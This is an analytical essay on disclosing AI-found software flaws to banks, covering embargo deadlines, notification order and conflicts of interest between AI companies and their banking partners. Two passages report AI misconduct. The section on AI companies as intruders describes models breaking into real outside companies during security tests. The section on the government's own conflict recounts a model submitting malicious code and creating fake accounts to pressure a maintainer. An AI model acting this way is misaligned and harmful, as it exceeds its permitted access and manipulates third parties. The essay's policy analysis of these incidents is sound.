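Suppose the maker of the invented payments package, which 40 banks run, needs 40 days to write a patch for a severe flaw, and half the banks install it within 30 days. Under Project Zero's present rule, the details come out on day 90, when about 13 banks are still unpatched. Under the February rule, they come out on day 60, with 25 banks unpatched. Under the 2028 rule, they come out on day 30, ten days before the patch exists, and all 40 banks are exposed. Anthropic's 2027 rule gives the same result unless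 Anthropic grants the 14-day extension. With the extension, full details normally do not come out until day 70, when 20 banks are still unpatched.

If users can't protect themselves without a patch, publishing a flaw before the patch is ready is always worse than waiting, considering that flaw alone. Publication makes it certain that attackers know about the flaw, when they otherwise might not. The benefit of a deadline comes from all the other flaws, because a maker that expects publication works faster. If a credible 30-day limit gets a maker to finish in 30 days instead of 90, average exposure before the patch falls by half a day at RAND's rate, by more than five days at ten times that rate and by 36 days at a hundred times.

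This is why it makes sense to be strict with makers in general but flexible in particular cases. A large software company can reorganise its repairs to meet a 30-day limit. A small firm that sells software to 40 banks, each of which must approve and test any change, may not be able to meet it, however hard it is pressed. Publishing its flaw would then harm the banks. Anthropic's exception for software that is hard to deploy, which gives critical infrastructure as its example, would probably cover the payments package. The exception needs its own deadline, agreed early, or it will become an open-ended embargo.

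The ESRB doubts that shorter deadlines or any other single fix will be enough. It wrote in July that "no fully effective mitigation framework currently exists" for the increased risk, though it expects the new models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run.

### Flaws with no quick patch

Some flaws have no patch to wait for before disclosure. In early November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, according to a summary on Digg. RSA is a widely used method for encrypting data and signing messages, and 1024 bits is an old, short key length. One weakness gets around older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns breaking 1024-bit keys in bulk.

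No single company makes RSA, so nobody could issue a fix. Longer keys have been the known remedy for years, and US standards required federal agencies to stop signing with 1024-bit keys after 2013. The remaining work is to find and replace the short keys in old devices, certificates and programs, which could take years at a bank with equipment from several decades.

An embargo can't last that long, because the chance that someone else finds the flaw keeps growing, reaching about 16% after three years even at RAND's rate. A few weeks of secrecy could still be useful if the finder uses them to warn the operators of the most important systems, who can change their keys first. After that, it is better to publish the conclusion, so that everyone sees the urgency, and to hold back the working method for as long as it stays secret. Anthropic's policy is similar for flaws that require a change to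 a technical standard, which get a separately agreed timetable.

### Two cases of selective early notice

In 2014, a Google researcher and then the Finnish company Codenomicon found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, within a couple of weeks of each other. It had gone unnoticed for about two years. Google fixed its own servers and reported the flaw to OpenSSL on 1 April. Cloudflare also had the fix in place before the public announcement on 7 April. Yahoo and many other large services learned of the flaw only when it became public, and no bank is known to have had a private warning. Soon after the announcement, somebody used the flaw to take the social insurance numbers of about 900 people from Canada's tax agency over a six-hour period.

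Telling Cloudflare early was defensible, since one repair there protected many websites. But nobody had published a rule for choosing whom to warn, so early warnings seem to have depended on personal contacts, and a bank had no way to request one.

The Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws stayed secret for a very long time. Project Zero told the chip makers in June 2017 and granted a rare exception to its 90-day limit. The chip makers told large cloud and computer companies, but smaller cloud firms later complained that they had not been told. Intel reportedly told some Chinese customers before it told the US government, whose cyber officials learned of the flaws from the news.

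At least two other research groups independently found Meltdown during the embargo. The secret came out after 216 days, partly because outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux operating system and worked out what they were for. At ten times RAND's rediscovery rate, there is a 29% chance that someone else finds a flaw during a 216-day embargo, so the outcome was unlucky but not strange. The justification for the long delay was that changes to processors and operating systems had to fit together, but that doesn't justify not telling the government, which runs and oversees many of the affected machines.

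### Four possible orders

The finder of a flaw in the payments package could start in any of four places.

| Who hears first | What it achieves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The maker alone | The people who can write the patch start at once, and very few others know | Banks can't prepare, and a slow maker holds everyone up |
| Shared suppliers and infrastructures, with the maker | Clearing houses, payment systems and hosting companies protect many firms with one repair | Firms outside the circle face rivals with a head start |
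| The supervisor, at the same time as the maker | The authorities can prepare for an outage and reach colleagues abroad | The supervisor can't write a patch, and its files become a target |
| All 40 banks together | Nobody gets an unfair advantage, and every bank can limit access to the package | One careless recipient out of 40 is enough for a leak |

The software's maker should hear of a flaw first in nearly every case. Operators of shared infrastructure have the best claim to hear second, and OpenAI's proposed criteria support this. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) explains that, after the PHP flaws, OpenAI suggested asking three things about each candidate for early notice: how far it protects others, how much time it needs to prepare, and whether it can be trusted with secret details. A clearing house does well on the first two tests because thousands of firms depend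 on it and it can install changes only in fixed windows. A small bank does badly on both if a supplier runs its systems, but the supplier then qualifies instead.

Under OpenAI's plan, the maintainers and their technical partners build the fix first, then organisations that protect others get a head start, and government comes third. Maintainers decide who is told. That is sensible for PHP, whose maintainers know the web hosting industry, but volunteers who maintain a small code library can't judge whether a clearing house in Frankfurt needs to know. FS-ISAC or a national cyber agency could advise them. The plan still needs work, since the PHP response took two months and Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, describes its ending as a stumble.

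The case for telling supervisors at once is that they have lacked information. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* reports that regulators had privately pressed for wider sharing of the findings. At this stage, though, a supervisor preparing for an outage needs to know only that payment software has a serious flaw, roughly how many firms run it and when to expect a patch. It can do without the technical details and, at first, probably without the product's name. This notice would have little downside and could go out in the first few days.

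Project Zero already publishes this kind of notice, listing the maker, product and date soon after it reports a flaw. Banks can use the list to reserve time for a patch, but attackers can use it to choose which program to scan. That was of little use to attackers when scanning took months of expert work, but it is of more use now. OpenAI warns that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability", and for bank software with only 40 users, the risk of a public listing seems to outweigh the benefit.

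### How early to tell the banks

The choice between telling all 40 banks and telling almost none is mostly a question of when to tell them. This can be shown by adding one more invented number to the model, a 1% chance per month that each bank that knows about the flaw leaks it to attackers. If all 40 hear on the first day of a 90-day embargo, the chance of a leak before the patch is 70%, and the average exposure from leaks is 38 days. If they hear one week before the patch, the chance is 9% and the average exposure is about 0.3 days.

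A week's notice also lets banks start their approvals and tests a week sooner, if the maker sends a test version of the patch with the warning. With a one-day exploit and the 30-day half-life, this would cut average exposure after the release from an estimated 42 days to 36. The risk of a leak adds only 0.3 days of expected exposure. Even a certain leak on the first morning would add seven days, one more than the notice saves. The calculation leaves out anyone else who uses the same code. If the software runs across the whole internet, a leak would harm millions of people who got no head start.

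Notifying banks on day 0 makes sense only if they can do something useful without a patch, such as restricting which machines can reach the payments server. In that case, the week's notice can be extended to a month, with a 33% chance of a leak under the same assumption. For a flaw in a system that settles other banks' payments, the protection could be worth that risk.

Put together, a workable order for the payments package would run as follows:

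1. On day 0, the finder tells the maker. If the maker doesn't answer within 15 days, the finder goes to a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
2. Within a few days, once the maker has confirmed the flaw, the supervisors get the short notice without technical details.
3. As soon as a protective step exists that works without the patch, the maker tells any clearing house, payment system or hosting company that runs the package.
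4. About a week before release, the maker sends all 40 banks a warning and a test version of the patch, on the same day and whatever their size or country.
5. On release day, the maker publishes the patch and says how urgent it is. The technical details can wait, though not for long.

The release day also matters. Many banks install changes at weekends, so a patch released on a Monday leaves them exposed for most of a week, while one released on a Friday fits their schedule. Friday releases suit other industries badly because they have fewer staff at weekends, but that hardly matters for software that only banks run.

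The planned order of disclosure no longer works if attackers learn of the flaw first. Under OpenAI's plan, maintainers and their partners revisit the timetable if someone exploits the flaw, it leaks, a public code change reveals it, or a stalled repair puts users at greater risk. In the first three cases, the maker should warn every affected bank and its supervisor on the same day, even without a patch, because the warning gives banks a chance to switch the package off and is little help to attackers who already know of the flaw.

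## What if the finder also sells to the bank?

Every disclosure plan leaves the finder some choices, such as how severe to call a flaw, whether to give the software's maker more time and whom to warn before the patch. Those choices are easier to trust when the finder gains nothing from them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell to large banks, and some of the same banks lend to Anthropic and OpenAI, invest in them or handle their share sales. There is no documented case of an AI company changing a flaw report to please a bank, but the ties are close, and outsiders would have trouble detecting such a change.

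### Five banks with early access to Mythos

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, in an offering worth $81.3 billion. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before the sale, lists Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley first among the underwriters, the banks that buy the new shares and resell them to investors. *Exclusive-Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (Wang and Vinn, 2026) reports 22 underwriters in all. *Anthropic’s IPO nets Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley $113 million apiece* (Chittum, 2026) gives the commitments and fees of five.

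All five banks reportedly had Mythos Preview in April, though Anthropic named only JPMorgan Chase. *Wall Street Banks Try Out Anthropic’s Mythos* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that Goldman, Citigroup, Bank of America and Morgan Stanley were testing the model by 13 April. *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (techpartner.news) cites a source who said Bank of America had been in Project Glasswing from the start. Morgan Stanley's chief executive, Ted Pick, confirmed to analysts that his bank had access.

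| Bank | Share of the offering | Fee | Other finance for Anthropic | Stake or joint business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 20.5% | $113 million | Credit lines of 2025 and 2026 | Investor; co-founder of an AI services company |
| Morgan Stanley | 20.5% | $113 million | Both credit lines; $63 billion computing deal | Investor |
| JPMorgan Chase | 10% | About $55 million | Both credit lines | Investor |
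| Citigroup | 10% | About $55 million | Both credit lines; $63 billion computing deal | — |
| Bank of America | 3% | About $16.5 million | 2026 credit line; $63 billion computing deal | — |

A credit line is a bank's standing promise to lend up to a limit. Seven banks gave Anthropic a $2.5 billion credit line in 2025, according to 李's Chinese business report *IPO临近“弹药库”加码！Anthropic被曝拟将信贷额度扩大至超百亿美元*. Reuters' *Anthropic’s pre-IPO credit facility set to exceed $10 billion, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) said that in August 2026 banks were competing to join a larger one, because a bigger loan could earn a bigger part in the share sale. By September the line was close to $15 billion, with about $1.25 billion from each of the most active lenders, according to the Chinese news agency 财联社's *Anthropic全力冲刺“世纪IPO* (2026). The terms may have changed since then.

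The computing deal, which the three banks in the table announced with the investment firm Blackstone, pays for the chips that run Anthropic's models (Bulusu, *Major US banks back $63bn facility for Anthropic's compute usage*, 2026). Goldman's growth fund invested in Anthropic in 2025 (Goldman Sachs, *Anthropic Raises $13B Series F at $183B Post-money Valuation*, 2025). In February 2026 Goldman and Morgan Stanley both got a share of the next funding round, and Anthropic lists JPMorgan as another investor in that round. Goldman then offered part of its share to wealthy clients and proposed to keep 17.5% of their profits if returns reached 8% (Private Banker International, *Wall Street banks offered Anthropic access on sharply different fees*). In May, Goldman and Anthropic helped found a company that will install Claude in mid-sized businesses (Anthropic, *Building a new enterprise AI services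 company*, 2026).

The overlap looks worse than it is. These are the largest investment banks in the United States, and any company selling $81 billion of shares would have hired most of them. The pattern of early access also fits badly with the idea that Anthropic gave Mythos to its lenders as a reward. Bank of America had the model from the start without having joined the 2025 credit line, while Barclays, Royal Bank of Canada and Japan's MUFG had joined it and don't appear in the April reports. Those three are foreign, though, and foreign banks generally waited longer.

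Some of the five are also customers. CNBC reported in 2025 that JPMorgan's internal AI portal ran on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In February 2026 it reported that Anthropic engineers had spent months inside Goldman building AI agents for accounting and compliance. Glasswing also creates customers, because Anthropic planned to charge partners $25 per million tokens (a token is a few characters of text) read and $125 per million written once the free credits ended. No public document shows what any of these banks pays.

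One bank's subscription cannot matter much to Anthropic, whose annual revenue was heading above $65 billion in September. Losing a lender would hurt more, since each of the top lenders supplied about a twelfth of its credit line. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company has also promised to buy computing power for years ahead, while its customers can leave at any time. Anthropic therefore has more reason to avoid offending large banks as a group than to do any one of them a favour.

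### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI relies on several of the same banks. In May it was preparing its own share sale with Goldman and Morgan Stanley, according to PYMNTS's *Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs Land Anthropic IPO*. Its $4 billion credit line of October 2024 came from nine banks, including JPMorgan, Citigroup, Goldman and Morgan Stanley. Since 2023, Morgan Stanley's financial advisers have used an assistant built on OpenAI's models.

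Anthropic worried about this overlap, though for commercial reasons. It asked senior officers at some of its underwriters to sign documents barring the core deal team from working with OpenAI, Hugging Face and other rivals for six months after the offering. Bankers told Wang and Vinn that such broad restrictions were rare, and one refused to sign. Because the restrictions applied to deal staff, they would not have stopped a bank's security team from using a rival's model.

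Google has a different kind of tie because it runs systems that financial firms depend on. In November 2021 it invested $1 billion in CME Group and signed a ten-year contract to move CME's systems to Google's cloud. CME Group owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, one of the eight designated US systems. If Google's researchers found a flaw in software that the exchange uses, Google could be the finder, the host and a shareholder.

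Google also funds Anthropic and can tie $30 billion of that funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Such targets give Anthropic another reason to retain paying customers and make it awkward for Anthropic to report a flaw in a Google product. Formal control is less of a worry because most of Anthropic's strategic business partners hold non-voting shares.

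### How a tie could change a report

A salesperson could protect a good customer by asking for more time to fix a flaw, without hiding it. Anthropic's rules allow extra time for software makers that are making progress, for infrastructure and, from January, for less severe flaws. The salesperson's request could easily fit those rules, and because many extensions are justified, an unjustified one is hard to spot. The delay harms everyone else who runs the software, but if a bank is the only user of a program it wrote, the delay mostly endangers that bank and its customers.

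Warning clients first is more harmful than it seems, because each client warned early could leak the flaw. Suppose 12 of the 40 banks that run the invented payments package are the AI company's clients, and the company tells them on the first day of a 90-day embargo. If, as assumed earlier, each informed bank has a 1% chance per month of leaking the flaw, there is a 30% chance that attackers learn of it before the patch. The other 28 banks bear that risk without getting an early warning. If the company warns the 12 only a week before the patch, the chance of a leak falls to about 3%, but the clients still get a week's head start.

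Glasswing's early months worked somewhat like this by design. Anthropic expected partners to share information with each other "to the extent they're able", while the nondisclosure agreement excluded outsiders. But nothing shows that JPMorgan was included because it was a customer or an investor.

An AI company can also profit by making a flaw sound worse than it is, since it sells both the tool that finds flaws and the tool that repairs them. Crisanto and colleagues report accusations that Anthropic amplified fear to draw attention to its products. Claude does grade flaws as more severe than maintainers do, but a cautious model would do that without anyone intending it. Anthropic also published both sets of grades, which a company trying to exaggerate severity would be unlikely to do. A bank's board that sees only a sales presentation doesn't get that comparison, so it should also ask for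 the maintainers' grades.

Contract terms can keep a supervisor from learning about a flaw. A confidentiality clause usually lets a bank disclose whatever the law requires, but US and EU rules generally don't require a bank to report a flaw that nobody has exploited. A bank that volunteers the information could therefore be in breach of contract. Federal examiners can inspect a bank's records whatever it has promised a supplier, but they have to know what to ask for. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act helps a little by requiring a bank's technology suppliers to cooperate with its authorities. The safest fix is a contract term that lets the bank tell any supervisor about any flaw at any time. Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners roughly that permission in May, six weeks after they started.

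The last conflict of interest is the bank's own. A bank that scans a supplier's product may find a flaw that also exposes its rivals, and it can then warn them, keep quiet or exploit the knowledge. Its sales staff could hint to a company treasurer that deposits are safer at their bank, or its traders could bet against a rival's shares. US securities law already requires brokers to have procedures against misusing inside information, and banks keep deal teams apart from traders for this reason. The security team needs the same separation. It may never have had it, because until recently it seldom had information useful to traders.

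Tracking who reads a warning would help too. During its share sale, Anthropic sent documents through a platform that logged which pages each banker opened and printed the banker's name across them. Details still reached the press, and bankers complained that they couldn't save copies, a restriction that would bother engineers testing a patch even more.

### When the AI company is the intruder

In 2026 several AI companies had to tell other firms that their models had broken into those firms' systems. OpenAI's agent entered Hugging Face's live systems in July. Between 30 July and 9 September Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up error had connected them to the internet. CNN's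 *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed a case of its own, and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems.

Anthropic judged its models' behaviour reckless and said it found no attempt by the models to conceal it. It is much less clear how soon each victim heard, and from whom. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, so it did not have to rely on OpenAI to report it.

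The disclosure policies set how many days a maker gets to repair its software, so they are a poor fit when a model has broken into a company, which needs to know within hours what the model touched. The EU's AI Act and California's law can require the developer to report a serious incident, but to an authority rather than to the victim. If the victim were a bank, a delay in telling it would also delay its report to its supervisor, because the 36-hour deadline starts only when the bank determines that it has had an incident. An AI company that sells to the bank would also be telling a customer that the company's own product had attacked it. That is probably the strongest commercial reason for silence in this subject, and a bank can deal with it in advance by requiring notice within a few hours in its contract.

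### Has a commercial tie ever changed a disclosure?

Commercial interests have influenced vulnerability disclosure outside AI. The clearest case is MedSec, which took its pacemaker findings to a short seller before telling the manufacturer. Intel's early warnings about Spectre and Meltdown also favoured large customers, although those customers had more machines to protect.

AI companies and banks have ties that create opportunities for favouritism, but there is no case of it on record. That is only mildly reassuring, since a softened report would look like an ordinary one and the embargo would hide it. Two pieces of evidence weigh against favouritism, though neither involves a bank. The overdue findings in Anthropic's public ledger concern open source projects, whose volunteers are rarely valuable customers, so overwork can explain late publication. Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and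 sells its models, raised concerns about Fable 5's safeguards in June, according to the administration, and this led to the shutdown of a product that Amazon itself sold.

The companies have said little about these ties. Anthropic, Goldman and Morgan Stanley declined to comment to Wang and Vinn on the share sale, and OpenAI did not respond. The banks testing Mythos in April declined to comment or had no immediate response. Anthropic also declined to discuss the sale of its shares to wealthy clients. Its general answer is that it is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh shareholders' interests against those of people its conduct affects, and that a trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake elects most of its board. This structure may influence policy, but trustees are unlikely to review individual decisions, such as whether to give one software maker two more weeks.

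### Google's record with a fixed deadline

A published disclosure deadline that applies to everyone leaves the finder no case-by-case decision for a client to influence. Google's Project Zero is the best test of such a deadline, because its researchers work for a company that makes much of the software they examine. Its figures for 2019 to 2021 allow a comparison between Google and other vendors.

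| Maker | Flaws reported | Fixed within 90 days | Average time to fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 56 | 53 (95%) | 44 days |
| Apple | 84 | 73 (87%) | 69 days |
| Microsoft | 80 | 61 (76%) | 83 days |

Google's better result doesn't prove favouritism, but it could reflect some, since a colleague's report may get quicker attention. Without the numbers, nobody could raise the question. The team has also publicly criticised its employer, complaining in November 2022 that several phone makers, including Google, had not passed on fixes for a graphics chip months after the chip's designer supplied them. It has been strict with competitors too. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch, and Microsoft objected that customers would suffer.

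The weak spot is the rare exceptions, because one of them was for Spectre and Meltdown. Google used the longer embargo to protect its own cloud service while smaller, competing cloud companies knew nothing about the flaws. There were good technical reasons for the delay, and there is no evidence that Google wanted an advantage from it, but Google still gained one.

A deadline also doesn't determine who learns of a vulnerability before the patch, or which products the researchers examine. An AI company could partly address this with little effort by publishing every deadline extension afterward, along with the reason for it and whether the product's maker was a customer, lender or investor.

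### When early warnings were for sale

The obvious alternative is to let a neutral coordinator decide, and the usual candidate is CERT/CC, whose parent organization at Carnegie Mellon must stay free of conflicts of interest. But the clearest precedent for selling early notice comes from CERT/CC's history.

In October 2000 CERT/CC adopted a rule that it would normally publish a flaw 45 days after receiving the report. In April 2001 it joined an electronics trade association to launch the Internet Security Alliance. Members reportedly paid between $2,500 and $70,000 a year, depending on their size, and could hear about threats up to 45 days before the public did. Critics objected that taxpayers funded much of CERT/CC's work but would get its warnings after the paying members.

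The scheme had some justification, since CERT/CC needed money, large companies ran much of the infrastructure, and members had to promise confidentiality. But a fee limits warnings to those who can pay, and a small clearing house may need a warning more than a large retailer does.

Advance warnings also leaked. In March 2003 somebody using the name "hack4life" posted several of CERT/CC's unpublished warnings on a public mailing list. CERT/CC suspected that the drafts had come from one of the organisations that received them in advance. Nobody showed that the source was a paying member, and software makers received drafts too, so the episode is stronger evidence against sharing drafts widely than against charging for early access.

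A coordinator is therefore neutral only as long as its funding is. This matters now because CERT/CC is short of analysts and Gold Eagle is sending it more work. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might be the ideal home for projects like Glasswing in the medium term. If AI companies and banks funded such a body, the fee should be compulsory and they should get nothing in return, especially not earlier warnings. Meanwhile, Anthropic still chooses who gets access. In October it replaced the single programme with three tiers of access, for which security teams apply to Anthropic.

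### Lessons from auditors and rating agencies

Finance has long dealt with inspectors paid by the companies they inspect. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work there, and Enron collapsed the next year. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the listed companies they audit, and required a new lead partner on each audit every five years.

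Researchers disagree about how much those other fees mattered. In 2002, Frankel, Johnson and Nelson found that companies paying more of them managed their earnings more, while DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found that auditors who received more of them were no less willing to warn that a client might fail. Breaches have continued under the new law. In 2019 PwC paid more than $7.9 million to settle charges that it broke the independence rules on 19 jobs for 15 clients.

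A similar ban would suit an AI company that certified a bank as secure. It would be a mistake for one that only reports flaws, because the company's product is the model that finds them, and banning sales to banks would deny them a tool they need. The EU's independence rules for bank testers have the same drawback, but they work because a bank can choose among many testing firms.

Credit ratings are the closer parallel. The company that issues a bond usually pays for its rating, much as a bank might pay the company that grades its flaws. After the mortgage crisis the SEC kept that arrangement but barred anyone with sales duties from taking part in a rating. In 2022 S&P paid $20 million after reporting that its commercial staff had pressed analysts about the rating of a mortgage deal. The rule did not stop the pressure, but it made an ordinary conversation between colleagues a violation that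 someone had to record.

AI companies could quickly copy that wall. The people who grade flaws and set dates would have no sales targets, and sales staff would not be allowed to contact them about an open case. The published policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Project Zero don't appear to describe such a wall.

Underwriting has its own conflict-of-interest rule, which shows how such rules fail. An underwriter with a large enough interest in the issuing company must disclose it and sometimes bring in an independent underwriter to check the documents. In July 2021 Goldman led a share offering in which it had such a conflict, and no independent underwriter took part, according to FINRA, the US brokerage industry's own regulator. The rule covers ownership and money from the sale, but not whether an underwriter and its client know about unfixed flaws in each other's systems.

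### The auditors promised to the White House

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the White House to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The promises carry out a voluntary accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September.

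The audits have no track record yet. Oddly, the companies will choose their auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check. The companies will also pay them, which recreates the conflict of interest seen at Enron unless the standards limit what else the auditors may sell. Nothing announced so far indicates that the audits will cover flaw reports.

If they did, the auditor could compare the treatment of customers with that of everyone else. Suppose a company reported 200 flaws in a year, 50 of them to customers, and gave extensions for 10 of the customers' flaws (20%) and 15 of the others (10%). With numbers this small, a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten. An auditor would need several years of figures, or would have to read the messages that led to each extension. Reading the messages is the better method, but it needs access that only a contract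 or a law can guarantee.

### The government's own conflict

The government that runs Gold Eagle also wants American AI companies to succeed. In April, Trump administration officials encouraged the large banks to use Mythos to look for flaws, according to Insurance Journal. The Treasury leads the clearinghouse, houses the supervisor of national banks and benefits politically when AI shares do well. In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10% in Intel, whose processors were at the centre of the Spectre and Meltdown flaws. A report of another such flaw in Intel's processors could now go to a government that owns part of the company.

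The US government's leverage over AI companies is a likelier danger than a bias in their favour. A company that needs the government's approval to release its next model has little reason to complain that Gold Eagle is slow or that officials mishandled a report. It may also send its findings to Gold Eagle when warning a foreign bank directly would be quicker. The government's conduct in 2026 doesn't suggest a simple bias towards AI companies. In the same week that the Treasury and the Federal Reserve summoned bank chiefs to discuss Mythos, Anthropic was in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, as Bloomberg reported. In June the Commerce Department's order cut off everyone's access to Anthropic's newest models.

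Britain's government has a smaller conflict of the same kind. During a test by its AI Security Institute in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The institute itself investigated the attack, which had come from its own test. It published its account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident*, in October and said that no harm had resulted.

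The United States has separated promotion from oversight before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split it in 1974. After the ValuJet crash of 1996, Congress removed the promotion of air travel from the aviation regulator's mission. Both changes followed years of criticism, whereas Gold Eagle is five months old. Moving it out of the Treasury now would take time that its overloaded coordinators don't have. The Treasury's inspector general could instead examine the closed cases each year and publish how long reports took, broken down by whether the software's maker had a contract, a licence application or a shareholder in the government.
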